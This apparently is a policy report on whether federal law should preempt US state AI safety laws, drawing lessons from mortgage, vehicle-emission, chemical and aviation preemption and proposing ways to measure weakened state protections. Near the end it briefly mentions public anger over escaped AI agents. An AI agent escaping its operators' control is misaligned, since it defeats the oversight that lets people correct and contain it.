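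The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires. When California makes a company publish a safety framework, people in Ohio can read it too, and the product they use doesn't change. But a law that required developers to build in a shutdown switch or withhold a model would let a single legislature decide what the rest of the country could use.

The benefits of safety rules also cross state lines. If a California law prevented an engineered pandemic, most of the people it saved would live outside the state. A legislature that considered only its own residents would therefore probably require too little protection against catastrophes, which is a good reason for Congress to set a national minimum.

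An act of Congress would answer the democratic objection because every state is represented there, but White House pressure or an agency policy statement would not.

### Federal information and expertise

According to National Law Review, the White House framework would keep states from regulating AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. This argument is serious because a state official who reads a developer's summary of biological risks can't check it against intelligence about which groups are trying to build a weapon. Federal testers can run classified evaluations, and diplomats can negotiate with other countries. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who wants states to do more, agrees that the federal government has a unique leadership role (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

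Federal officials can use this expertise without overriding state law, as CAISI did when it tested models throughout 2026 while SB 53 was in force. The state laws can also help federal experts. Gluck notes that California may pass incident reports to the federal government, which doesn't require any itself, and that New York may share them with other government bodies. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security, so a company doesn't have to reveal a dangerous finding to comply.

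Washington's advantage is also partly unrealized. CAISI has a small budget and has lost two directors this year. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* warns that the government may not yet have the in-house capacity to evaluate frontier risks quickly and well enough. It recommends strengthening CAISI and connecting it to the national security agencies. A Lawfare article likewise urges the administration to hire technical talent before the next sudden threat. These are good reasons to fund federal oversight, but they also mean that states would be giving up working laws for an institution that is not ready.

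### Detailed rules and licensed auditors

Supporters' argument is strongest when they compare regulators. The Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence". Bullock thinks those phrases are too vague to guarantee a working system. Schruers raised the same problem from the industry side, saying lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and which standards apply.

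A federal agency could settle such questions through detailed rules and licensing. Bullock argues that federal agencies have built up this skill over decades, and that the Illinois government at its best has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity at its worst.

That comparison may be too harsh on the states, which already license doctors, accountants and insurers. Illinois could create a rulemaking office like New York's, and several states could share a licensing body. But if each state created its own, an auditor approved in Illinois might not be accepted in New York, and the few qualified auditors would spend time on license applications instead of inspections. Uniform licensing would improve safety as well as save money.

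The safety benefit of a national standard depends on whether Congress pays for enforcement. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said that without federal workers to enforce the Great American AI Act draft, "it's just words on paper". NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" because it could expose trade secrets. If industry lobbying removed the audits but kept the preemption, the standard would be uniform but weaker.

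Congress could also license auditors for the whole country without limiting what states may require. It could still let Illinois, for example, require an extra audit by one of those auditors.

### Bullock's argument for building federal capacity early

Bullock's argument for a federal regime is about timing, and it runs in five steps.

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
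2. If it does, the government will probably need to intervene heavily.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work. It has far more expertise and money than the states, and it is the only body that can realistically handle complex national security projects.
4. Nobody can build a competent regulator in days or even months.
5. So the federal government should start building one now.

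In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a general strategy of avoiding overregulation of AI in the short term while building the government's ability to act later. They write that if officials wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models support the fourth step, because alarmed officials had no better procedure ready. An agency with trained staff and a published process might have found a narrower fix, or concluded that no fix was needed.

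Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away will reject the first step, but wasting some money on an unnecessary agency is better than risking that officials will have to improvise during a disaster. A better objection is that a powerful regulator could come under the control of people who ignore safety or use it to punish companies they dislike. Hearings, published standards and judicial review would reduce that danger, but they would not make a reluctant commerce secretary act.

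Congress could fund CAISI and write auditing rules without preempting SB 53, so the argument does not support preemption. The connection is political, because lawmakers who want to preempt state laws may accept a strong federal agency only in exchange for preemption. Bullock is willing to make that trade, but not on the June draft's terms.

### Who wants a single standard, and on what terms

Supporters of preemption differ over what should replace state law. S&P Global (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and the US Chamber of Commerce backed a moratorium on state and local AI rules. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), from a coalition organized by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, argues that Congress should preempt certain state laws for a limited period while it develops a lasting framework. But Congress might feel less urgency to finish that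 framework once companies had the relief they wanted.

CCIA is more flexible than its estimate suggests. Schruers said in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real issue is whether the country has a harmonized approach. The group still opposes individual state bills. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

AI companies are divided. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills as part of a voluntary partnership with the federal government. That August, it suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European code. This would have reduced duplicate work, but the federal agreements are voluntary and mostly secret, so Californians could have lost public information. Meta, which also complains of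 a patchwork of state laws, created a political committee in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

Anthropic also prefers a federal standard, but it endorsed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for Congress. Jung reports that the company has since argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". Anthropic already publishes detailed safety documents, so laws that require the same of its rivals burden it relatively little. That may partly explain its position, but it doesn't make it wrong.

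Some large investors have funded the campaign for preemption. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes what it sees as a patchwork of state rules. The firm says it is defending startups that can't afford to comply with 50 sets of laws. Since the frontier safety laws exempt nearly all startups, that argument applies mainly to broader state rules.

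State officials from both parties mostly want to keep their powers. In *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, the National Association of Attorneys General reports opposition from 36 state and territorial attorneys general, who would lose laws they now enforce. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR that she dislikes patchworks of laws and would welcome strong federal legislation, but wants states to remain able to pass their own laws until it exists.

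Safety groups tend to support federal duties but distrust the preemption attached to them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the June draft's licensed auditors but said states should keep leading. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". EPIC would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections.

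The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* also replies to the White House. It calls the choice between a coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws false, because the alternative to state law has been almost no lasting federal AI law. It adds that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway. This weakens the claim that any regulation will make the United States lose the AI race, although supporters of preemption could answer that China's rules are at least national.

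### The governors' proposal to divide the work

On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association proposed principles that would divide responsibility by type of risk. Its *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says the principles should help states build a shared approach and inform the next Congress. Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, led the council that wrote the principles.

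Under the governors' proposal, the federal government would handle national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious security breaches and safety incidents, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026). They ask that federal and state rules not duplicate each other or favor large companies over small ones.

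The governors accept much of the case for uniformity. Their division of authority would give Washington catastrophic risk from frontier models, the main subject of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because that risk is mostly national and arises during development. None of the four governors leads a state with such a law, which may have made that concession easier. But they will judge any attempt at preemption against the association's principles of federalism, as Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports, and they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

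The division works well in clear cases. Federal officials are better placed to assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a state can decide whether its schools may use chatbots. It works less well in cases like the self-harm chatbot, where a state may be able to protect residents only by requiring a developer to change how it trains a model.

Timing is the other difficulty. Obernolte said on the day of the governors' announcement that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill before the end of the year. At the December 1 panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and EPIC's Alan Butler did not expect the president to sign one by then. If Fiefia and Butler are right, state laws will remain the only source of mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports through most of 2027, even though the governors would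 prefer the federal government to handle the risks those laws address.

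## What happened when federal rules displaced state safeguards in other industries?

When weaker federal rules displaced state mortgage laws in 2004, lenders made riskier loans. Air travel became very safe under strict federal rules that leave the states almost no role. Car emissions and chemicals are mixed cases, because Congress let states keep part of their power. Only the mortgage case has studies comparing lenders that federal officials exempted from state law with lenders still subject to it.

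| Industry | Floor or ceiling | Federal rules when they displaced state law | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, 2004 | Ceiling for national banks | Laxer than the stronger state laws | Loan terms, borrowers' credit scores, defaults |
| Vehicle emissions, 1967 | Floor for California; since 1977 other states may copy California | Largely borrowed from California | Tailpipe pollution; share of new cars under California's standards |
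| Chemicals, 2016 | Ceiling once federal officials have ruled on a chemical | Few restrictions in force | Missed deadlines and finished rules |
| Aviation, 1926 onward | Ceiling on safety rules | Strict for the time, and stricter later | Accidents and deaths |

### Mortgages

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. By the end of 2006, 20 states and the District of Columbia had strong laws of this kind, according to *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010). The laws restricted loan features that made borrowers more likely to lose their homes, such as penalties for early repayment and "balloon" payments (large sums due at the end of the loan). Some also required lenders to check that a borrower could afford to repay.

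In early 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage credit. Banks supported the change, saying that they had to design different products for different states and that the cost discouraged them from offering some services, according to the OCC's *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004). A similar argument now appears in the AI debate.

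The OCC replaced the state laws with its own standard, which prohibited banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what they could recover by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. Consumer groups called that standard insufficient when the OCC proposed it, and asked the agency to prohibit specific practices as unfair or deceptive. In the final rule, the OCC added a general ban on unfair and deceptive lending practices. Otherwise it relied largely on guidelines, bank examinations and supervisory orders, which Ding and colleagues describe as less strict and more opaque than the binding state laws.

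#### What happened to defaults

Ding and colleagues studied about 1.1 million nonprime loans, meaning loans outside the safest category, that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. The researchers counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law, in states with and without strong lending laws.

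The effect was clearest for fixed-rate refinancing, in which a borrower replaces an existing mortgage with a new one at a set interest rate.

1. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35% lower in states with strong laws than in other states.
2. After the exemption, they were only 14% lower. The ratio between the two groups of states had risen from 0.65 to 0.86, or by about a third.
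3. The equivalent ratio for independent companies rose too, by roughly a tenth, so some of the change probably reflected the wider market.
4. Dividing one increase by the other leaves a 20% rise in the odds of default, which the researchers attribute to preemption.

About 12% of fixed-rate refinancing loans in the sample defaulted, and a 20% rise in the odds would bring that rate to about 14%. This is a noticeable increase but a small part of the foreclosure crisis. The effect was close to zero for adjustable-rate refinancing, and loans to buy a home, which state laws generally restricted less, showed no comparable increase.

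The size of the effect is uncertain, and the 20% figure is less reliable than the direction of the effect. The sample left out loans that borrowers had paid off or lost to foreclosure before December 2006, and a quarter of the loans were in California. Some lenders also moved into the exempt group by switching to a national charter or selling themselves to a national bank, so part of the change may reflect which lenders were in the group. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), still finds a larger increase in default risk among exempt loans. However, it describes the results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, the category with almost no effect in the 2010 version.

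#### How competitors responded

In *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015) looked at the terms of the loans. They compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so a local change in demand for credit should have affected both groups. As a check, they added loans from states without predatory lending laws.

After the exemption, national banks became about 14% more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty, in a sample where about 30% of loans had one. The exempt banks also accepted weaker borrowers, with credit scores averaging 40 points lower and larger loans relative to the value of their homes.

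Lenders that still had to obey state law could not match the national banks on terms that state law restricted, so they competed by offering risky features that it allowed. They became 7% more likely to offer adjustable rates and 4% to 5% more likely to offer loans that let borrowers pay only the interest at first. These changes occurred only in counties where national banks already had a large share of the market. In the more competitive counties, loans from the lenders under state law became 3.5% more likely to default.

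The figures come from a 2015 draft, but the published paper, *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, keeps the findings on prepayment penalties and competition. If preemption also pushed some lenders under state law toward riskier loans, as the competition finding suggests, Ding and colleagues may have underestimated the harm, because they used lenders under state law as their comparison group.

The damage was also hard to see at first. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) estimates that preemption raised lending by 11% a year from 2004 to 2006, and links the extra credit to faster growth in house prices and local jobs. Late payments fell during those years, probably because struggling borrowers could refinance or sell while prices were rising, so an official who evaluated the exemption in 2006 could have concluded that it was working. Late payments increased once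 the housing market declined.

#### The OCC's defense

Comptroller John Dugan denied that preemption had contributed to the crisis. In a statement from the OCC (2008), he said that national banks made only 10% of subprime loans in 2006 and that predatory lenders "avoided national banks like the plague". He blamed lenders and brokers that the states licensed and could have regulated more strictly.

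Dugan had a point about who made the worst loans. Ding and colleagues found that even after 2004, national banks' loans defaulted less often than those of independent companies in every category they studied. State laws clearly did not stop all reckless lending. But Dugan was comparing national banks with other lenders, while the studies measured how national banks changed once the state laws no longer applied to them. National banks could have become less safe while remaining safer than their competitors.

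Uniformity probably also saved some banks money. *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen, 2004), a study by the OCC itself, examined how bank share prices moved when the agency announced preemption. The results are consistent with the view that state lending laws burdened smaller multistate banks most. But share prices are an imperfect measure of compliance savings, because they can also rise when investors expect a bank to profit from riskier loans.

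In 2010, after the loans had gone bad and the crisis had hit, Congress narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state consumer protection laws and ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries.

### Why floors and ceilings fail differently

William Buzbee, an environmental law scholar, argues that a federal floor and a federal ceiling are very different, even when they contain the same number, because regulators make mistakes. *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee 2007) attributes these mistakes to causes including outdated information, inertia, and capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. If a floor is too low, a state can add a stricter rule, and the results may persuade Congress to raise the floor, but only the federal government can correct a ceiling that is too low. Buzbee therefore calls a ceiling a "unitary federal choice" and warns that it can freeze regulation in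 place.

The mortgage exemption fits this account well. The OCC thought its ability-to-repay standard was enough, and states that disagreed could no longer apply their own laws to national banks.

A weakness in Buzbee's argument is that a state cannot correct a federal floor that is too strict. If Congress required an expensive and useless test, every company in the country would have to run it. Floors also leave companies subject to several lawmakers and overlapping duties, as Buzbee (2009) acknowledges in a later chapter. His argument is strongest when too little protection would do much more harm than too much, or when officials know so little that they are likely to need several attempts to get the rules right.

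In *Preemption Hard Look Review, Regulatory Interaction, and the Quest for Stewardship*, Buzbee also proposes that judges require an agency to invite comments, support its factual claims and answer contrary evidence before it displaces state law. He reasons that requests for preemption usually come from companies that want less regulation, and that an agency under political pressure may grant them without checking whether state laws are causing the harm those companies describe. The OCC invited comments and received about 2,600, so a comment period alone would not have been enough. A judge applying Buzbee's test could also have asked for evidence that the two new federal standards would protect borrowers as well as the state laws had.

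### California's vehicle emission waiver

In the 1960s, carmakers feared having to build different cars for different states. California had started controlling pollution from cars before the federal government did, and other states were becoming more active. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but let California apply for waivers to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt standards identical to California's. They can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

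Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed this history in September 2026 in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has granted California more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one. Seventeen other states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimates that states following them account for about 40% of new cars and other light vehicles and 25% of new heavy ones.

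The first federal emission standards largely copied California's. In 1988 the state began requiring onboard systems that detect faults in a car's pollution controls, two years before Congress required them nationwide. Many carmakers have built all their vehicles to California's standards because making two versions costs more, according to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*. According to the EPA, new cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Nobody can say how much of that improvement California caused, because federal standards and engine technology were also changing. But the waiver did not prevent a national car market, and it gave Congress a working example to copy.

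#### The campaign against the waivers

The waiver also gave opponents a single target. In February 2025 the EPA relabeled three of California's waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent agency rules quickly and without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. Congress voted to cancel the waivers, and Trump signed the measures on June 12, 2025. The waivers covered California's plan to phase out new gasoline cars by 2035 and two sets of standards for trucks.

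California and ten other states sued the same day. They noted in their complaint that both the Senate parliamentarian and Congress's auditors had concluded that the act did not cover these waivers, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. In February 2026, the judge told the states that some of their claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*.

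In 2026 the EPA relabeled six more waivers, including one from 2009. This time California won a preliminary injunction on September 2, when Howell ordered the EPA to withdraw or correct the relabeling (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*, 2026). The administration has appealed, arguing that the judge intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*, 2026). The Justice Department has also sued California, arguing that a federal energy law preempts the state's limits on carbon dioxide from cars (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Sues California Over Car Emissions Rules*, 2026).

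On February 12, 2026, the EPA removed the federal floor by repealing all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, *Final Rule*, 2026). But the agency maintains that the ban on state standards "continues to apply by its own force", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If that is right, a state without a waiver can't limit these emissions even though the federal government no longer does.

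Legal scholars use the term "null preemption" when federal law blocks state standards but no federal standard replaces them. Most writing on preemption assumes that there is a replacement, as *Null Preemption* (2010) points out. For vehicle emissions, Congress enacted preemption alongside federal standards, and the EPA removed those standards decades later. California's older standards remain in force for now, and Grist calls them the country's most important government policy on vehicle emissions.

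### Chemicals

Federal chemical regulation was weak for decades. A 1976 law let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without a safety review, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. States began to act instead, for example by banning certain flame retardants and the use of BPA, a plastic ingredient, in baby bottles. Manufacturers came to want a credible federal system partly because state rules were multiplying.

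Congress responded in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which requires the EPA to review chemicals already in use and displaces state restrictions in stages.

1. The EPA selects a high-priority chemical and publishes the scope of its review. States then can't adopt new restrictions on the uses and risks within that scope.
2. This pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses its deadline, which is three years after the review starts, or three and a half with an extension.
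3. If the EPA finds no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict the uses it reviewed. If it finds one, it must write a rule, and states can act until that rule takes effect.

States also kept the restrictions they had adopted before April 22, 2016, and they can ask the EPA for exemptions.

The new federal duties were much stronger on paper than the old ones, but the EPA was slow to carry them out. It finished only one of its first ten evaluations on time. The pause on new state restrictions for the next 20 chemicals began in 2020. The EPA had not finished its evaluations of them when the extended deadline passed in mid-2023, and states regained their power to act. In March 2024, almost eight years after the act passed, the agency issued its first restriction based on the new evaluations, a ban on the most common form of asbestos.

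It is much harder to establish whether the pause increased people's exposure to harmful chemicals. No study appears to compare exposure with and without the pause, as the mortgage researchers did for defaults, and some states might not have passed new restrictions anyway. The clearest lesson is about the deadline, which Congress used to make sure that the EPA could not block the states indefinitely by being late.

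### Aviation

Aviation is the best example for supporters of a single federal standard. Congress put pilots and aircraft under federal licensing in 1926, when commercial flying was new and states had few rules to displace. It strengthened the system in 1958 by creating what is now the Federal Aviation Administration, two years after a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Courts generally hold that only the federal government can regulate aviation safety, so a state can't set its own standards for pilot training or cockpit equipment, though injured passengers can still seek damages under state law.

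US airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash while carrying hundreds of millions of passengers a year. That period began after an accident near Buffalo in February 2009 and ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

Uniform rules probably helped, because planes cross state lines and crews can't switch procedures at each border. But the federal rules are also strict. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before a new design can carry passengers. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings, including the FAA's mistakes. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, so regulators can learn from those too.

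Aviation's safety record doesn't prove that barring states from setting stricter rules is safer than letting them, since no group of states kept stricter rules for comparison. Better engines, radar and collision warnings also made flying safer, and other wealthy countries have achieved similar results.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the failure Buzbee describes. The FAA had delegated much of its safety review to Boeing employees, and it approved a flight control system that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did. No US state could have grounded it, but foreign regulators provided some of the independent judgment that states can provide when federal rules set only a minimum standard.

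### What carries over to AI

The mortgage and aviation cases suggest that the strength of the federal rules, and of the agency enforcing them, matters more than uniformity. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from setting stricter rules, but its own duties are stricter than the states' in most respects, so the OCC's exemption for national banks is an imperfect parallel. The comparison would be closer if Congress passed the bill and then underfunded the new regulator, or if a commerce secretary wrote weak requirements for safety frameworks. States could not then fill the gap, just as they could not with national banks after 2004.

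The comparison with current executive action is weaker because the OCC issued a binding regulation backed by a banking statute, whereas the FTC has only proposed a policy statement. The two cases do involve similar kinds of federal oversight. CAISI's unpublished tests and the September accord are more like the OCC's guidelines and examinations than like the FAA's licenses.

Two older statutes also contain solutions to problems in the current bills. One problem is who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Under the Clean Air Act, California makes that judgment itself, for its standards "in the aggregate", and the EPA can overrule it only on limited grounds. Congress could likewise treat Illinois's audit and incident reporting rules as a package. But the waiver fight shows that requiring federal approval for each state law is risky, because a hostile administration could try to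 have Congress cancel the approvals.

The FRONTIER Act would make California stop enforcing its framework requirement a year before the federal one began. Congress could use the chemical law as a model for closing that gap. It could keep state duties in force until the federal ones start, and return power to the states if the new regulator misses its deadlines. But the chemical law's three-year pause would be far too long for AI, because developers release new frontier models every few months.

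#### Few developers

Thousands of companies made mortgages, and the OCC exempted only some from state law, so the exempt lenders could be compared with the rest. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, and nearly all operate nationwide. A federal statute would release them all from state safety laws on the same day, leaving no similar developers to compare them with.

The small number of AI developers makes the finding about competition harder to apply. Mortgage lenders took more risk to avoid losing customers to exempt banks. AI developers also watch one another's releases, so a careful company might shorten its testing after a rival did. But a lender could sell a bad loan to investors within weeks, while a developer whose model caused a disaster would probably face lawsuits and public anger itself, which gives it a reason for caution that lenders lacked.

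#### Fast change

Lenders had used prepayment penalties for years before states restricted them, and by then researchers could measure the harm. Aircraft designs also change slowly, and the FAA can spend years reviewing a plane that will fly for decades. AI developers can introduce a new kind of risk between legislative sessions, so a federal ceiling that fits today's models may soon be out of date.

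Fast change is also an argument for a federal regulator, because an agency that can update detailed rules may adapt faster than 50 legislatures if it uses that power. The EPA's missed deadlines are a reason to doubt that such an agency would, and Buzbee would let states act in the meantime.

#### Little outcome data

Ding and colleagues could follow each loan month by month to see which borrowers stopped paying. Aviation investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and a century of accidents to learn from. But the frontier safety laws are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, so a few years without one after preemption would be very little evidence of whether the risk had increased. Mortgages also looked safer for two years after the OCC's exemption, although researchers had millions of loans to examine.

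## What evidence would show that state protections had been weakened?

Federal pressure has weakened state protections if they would have been stronger without it. Comparing one year with the next can't show this. States enacted slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but concern about AI was growing quickly, so they might have enacted many more without the December 2025 order. The drop might also have had nothing to do with federal pressure.

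The mortgage researchers dealt with this problem by comparing exempt lenders with lenders that still had to obey state law. A similar study could compare states more exposed to White House pressure with states less exposed to it, although there are very few frontier safety bills to study.

### Measures for each sense of weakening

| Sense | What to measure | What to compare it with | Rival explanations |
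|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Each duty that a state enacts, amends or repeals | Similar bills in states less exposed to federal pressure | Industry lobbying, worries about cost, a change of party |
| Enforcement | Investigations, lawsuits and penalties, relative to known incidents | The same office's record before the pressure began, and its work under other laws | Few breaches, small budgets, a new attorney general |
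| Developers' conduct | Checkable promises in safety frameworks, time from discovering an incident to reporting it, testing before release | The same company before the legal change | Competition, better testing tools, European rules, fear of lawsuits |

Counting the duties that state laws impose is more informative than counting the laws. Connecticut's 2026 AI law, SB 5, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but doesn't require risk assessments, incident reports or audits. A count of frontier safety laws would either include SB 5 as a fourth, which would overstate what Connecticut had done, or leave out its whistleblower protections.

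Bills often lose requirements without any federal pressure, as SB 53 lost its audit requirement months before the order. To attribute weaker bills to the White House, a researcher would have to show that bills lost more requirements after the order than they usually do. Illinois is evidence against this, because its legislators kept the audit requirement.

A year without fines under SB 53 would be ambiguous evidence of weaker enforcement, because it could mean either that every developer obeyed the law or that nobody checked. The clearest evidence would be an attorney general's internal record showing that the office dropped a case because of a federal lawsuit or a grant condition. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws for allegedly hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior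 With Kids* (2026). This is good evidence that states will still sue a leading developer, but not that they will enforce frontier safety laws.

Developers' conduct is the hardest to measure because they control most of the information. A researcher could archive every version of each company's safety framework and count the promises that an outsider could check, such as a commitment to use a named test with a stated threshold. Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a fall from 20 reports to 10 could mean that models had become safer or that companies had become less forthcoming. For incidents that outside researchers discovered, it would help to know how many the developer had already reported, and how quickly.

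The 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, provides a rough baseline for testing. It found that only three of the seven developers it graded reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, as CSIS notes. SB 53's duties began in January 2026, so grading the same companies again by the same criteria could give a before-and-after comparison. But European rules and public anger over escaped AI agents also changed companies' incentives in that period.

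### How lobbying, courts and local politics confuse the comparison

CSIS points out that a few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, give their views on nearly every frontier proposal. If they lobby equally hard everywhere, comparing two groups of states removes much of the effect of their lobbying. But if they responded to the order by leaving Republican states to the White House and concentrating on California and New York, fewer bills would pass in the less exposed states too, and the comparison would understate the effect of federal pressure.

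A court ruling could have a similar effect. If a judge blocked SB 53's publication requirement on First Amendment grounds in 2027, legislators in every state would probably become more cautious, including those the White House had never contacted. That caution would have little to do with federal policy if a developer had sued alone, but if the Justice Department had joined the suit, no one could tell exactly how much of it was due to federal policy.

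Local politics matter because one person can often stop a bill. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that governors and speakers at such a "choke point" can be "cowed and intimidated". That may be right, but a speaker can also block a bill because of a feud with the governor, as may have happened in Florida.

The November 2026 elections will complicate any study of the next session. Democrats flipped six governorships and won new attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. The elections could cause an increase in frontier safety laws and lawsuits in 2027, so such an increase would be poor evidence that the order had never deterred anyone.

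### A worked example with invented figures

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in one group with the change in another, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. Every figure in this example is invented.

Suppose a researcher sorts 20 states into two groups of ten, one more exposed to White House pressure and one less, based on how much broadband money each state could lose and whether the president's party runs its legislature. Legislators in each group introduce 20 frontier safety bills in the two years before the order and 20 in the two years after.

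| Invented figures | Passed before the order | Passed after the order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed states | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | Up 20 points |
| More exposed states | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | Up 5 points |

1. The pass rate in the less exposed states rises by 20 points, perhaps because AI incidents alarm voters across the country.
2. If the rate in the more exposed states had risen by the same amount, it would have reached 30%, or six bills.
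3. Those states pass only three.
4. The estimated effect of the pressure is therefore three lost bills, or 15 points.

Both groups pass more bills after the order, and the total rises from 6 to 11. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the order had deterred nobody.

The estimate depends heavily on the second step. The researcher could instead assume that the pass rate would have doubled in both groups. The more exposed states would then have passed four bills, and the estimated loss would be only one bill. Checking whether the groups moved together in earlier years would help the researcher choose between these assumptions, but there were few frontier safety bills then.

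Pass rates also don't count bills that legislators were discouraged from introducing. Suppose legislators in the more exposed states are so wary of the White House that they introduce only 10 bills after the order and pass three. Their pass rate is now 30%, as the second step predicted, so the method finds no effect even though they introduced half as many bills. The researcher should also compare the number of bills introduced. If the order also deters legislators in the less exposed states, the method will understate the national effect.

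Too few states have enacted frontier safety laws for this method to work. California enacted its law before the order, and New York and Illinois enacted theirs afterward. No Republican-led state has enacted one in either period, though a single new law in Utah or Tennessee would have changed this pattern. The pattern could mean that the White House scared off Republican legislators or that they had little interest in such laws.

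### AI bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

Trackers report different totals because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers anything related to AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) continues the count. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) gives lower totals from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) includes only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), written for a technology policy center at New York University, counts enacted laws.

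| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 bills introduced, 144 enacted | 1,561 introduced by March |
| NCSL | More than 1,000 introduced | More than 800 introduced by March 20 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 introduced, 20 passed or enacted | More introduced than in 2025, its policy director said in June |
| Brennen | 121 laws by July 1, 159 by the end of the year | 109 laws by July 1 |
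| Frontier safety laws, by year signed | 2 (California and New York) | 1 (Illinois) |

Even the same tracker's figures depend on the date. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), published that November, still listed 1,136 bills and 136 laws. A fair comparison between years needs figures from the same tracker on the same date in each year, and only Brennen's July 1 figures provide that.

The totals are good evidence that the order did not stop legislators from proposing AI bills. By March 2026, MultiState had already found 29% more bills than in all of 2025. The totals are almost useless for measuring frontier safety, because only 2 of the 144 laws in MultiState's 2025 count were frontier safety laws, and the count would have barely changed without them. Nearly half of the 144 dealt with deepfakes, and only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

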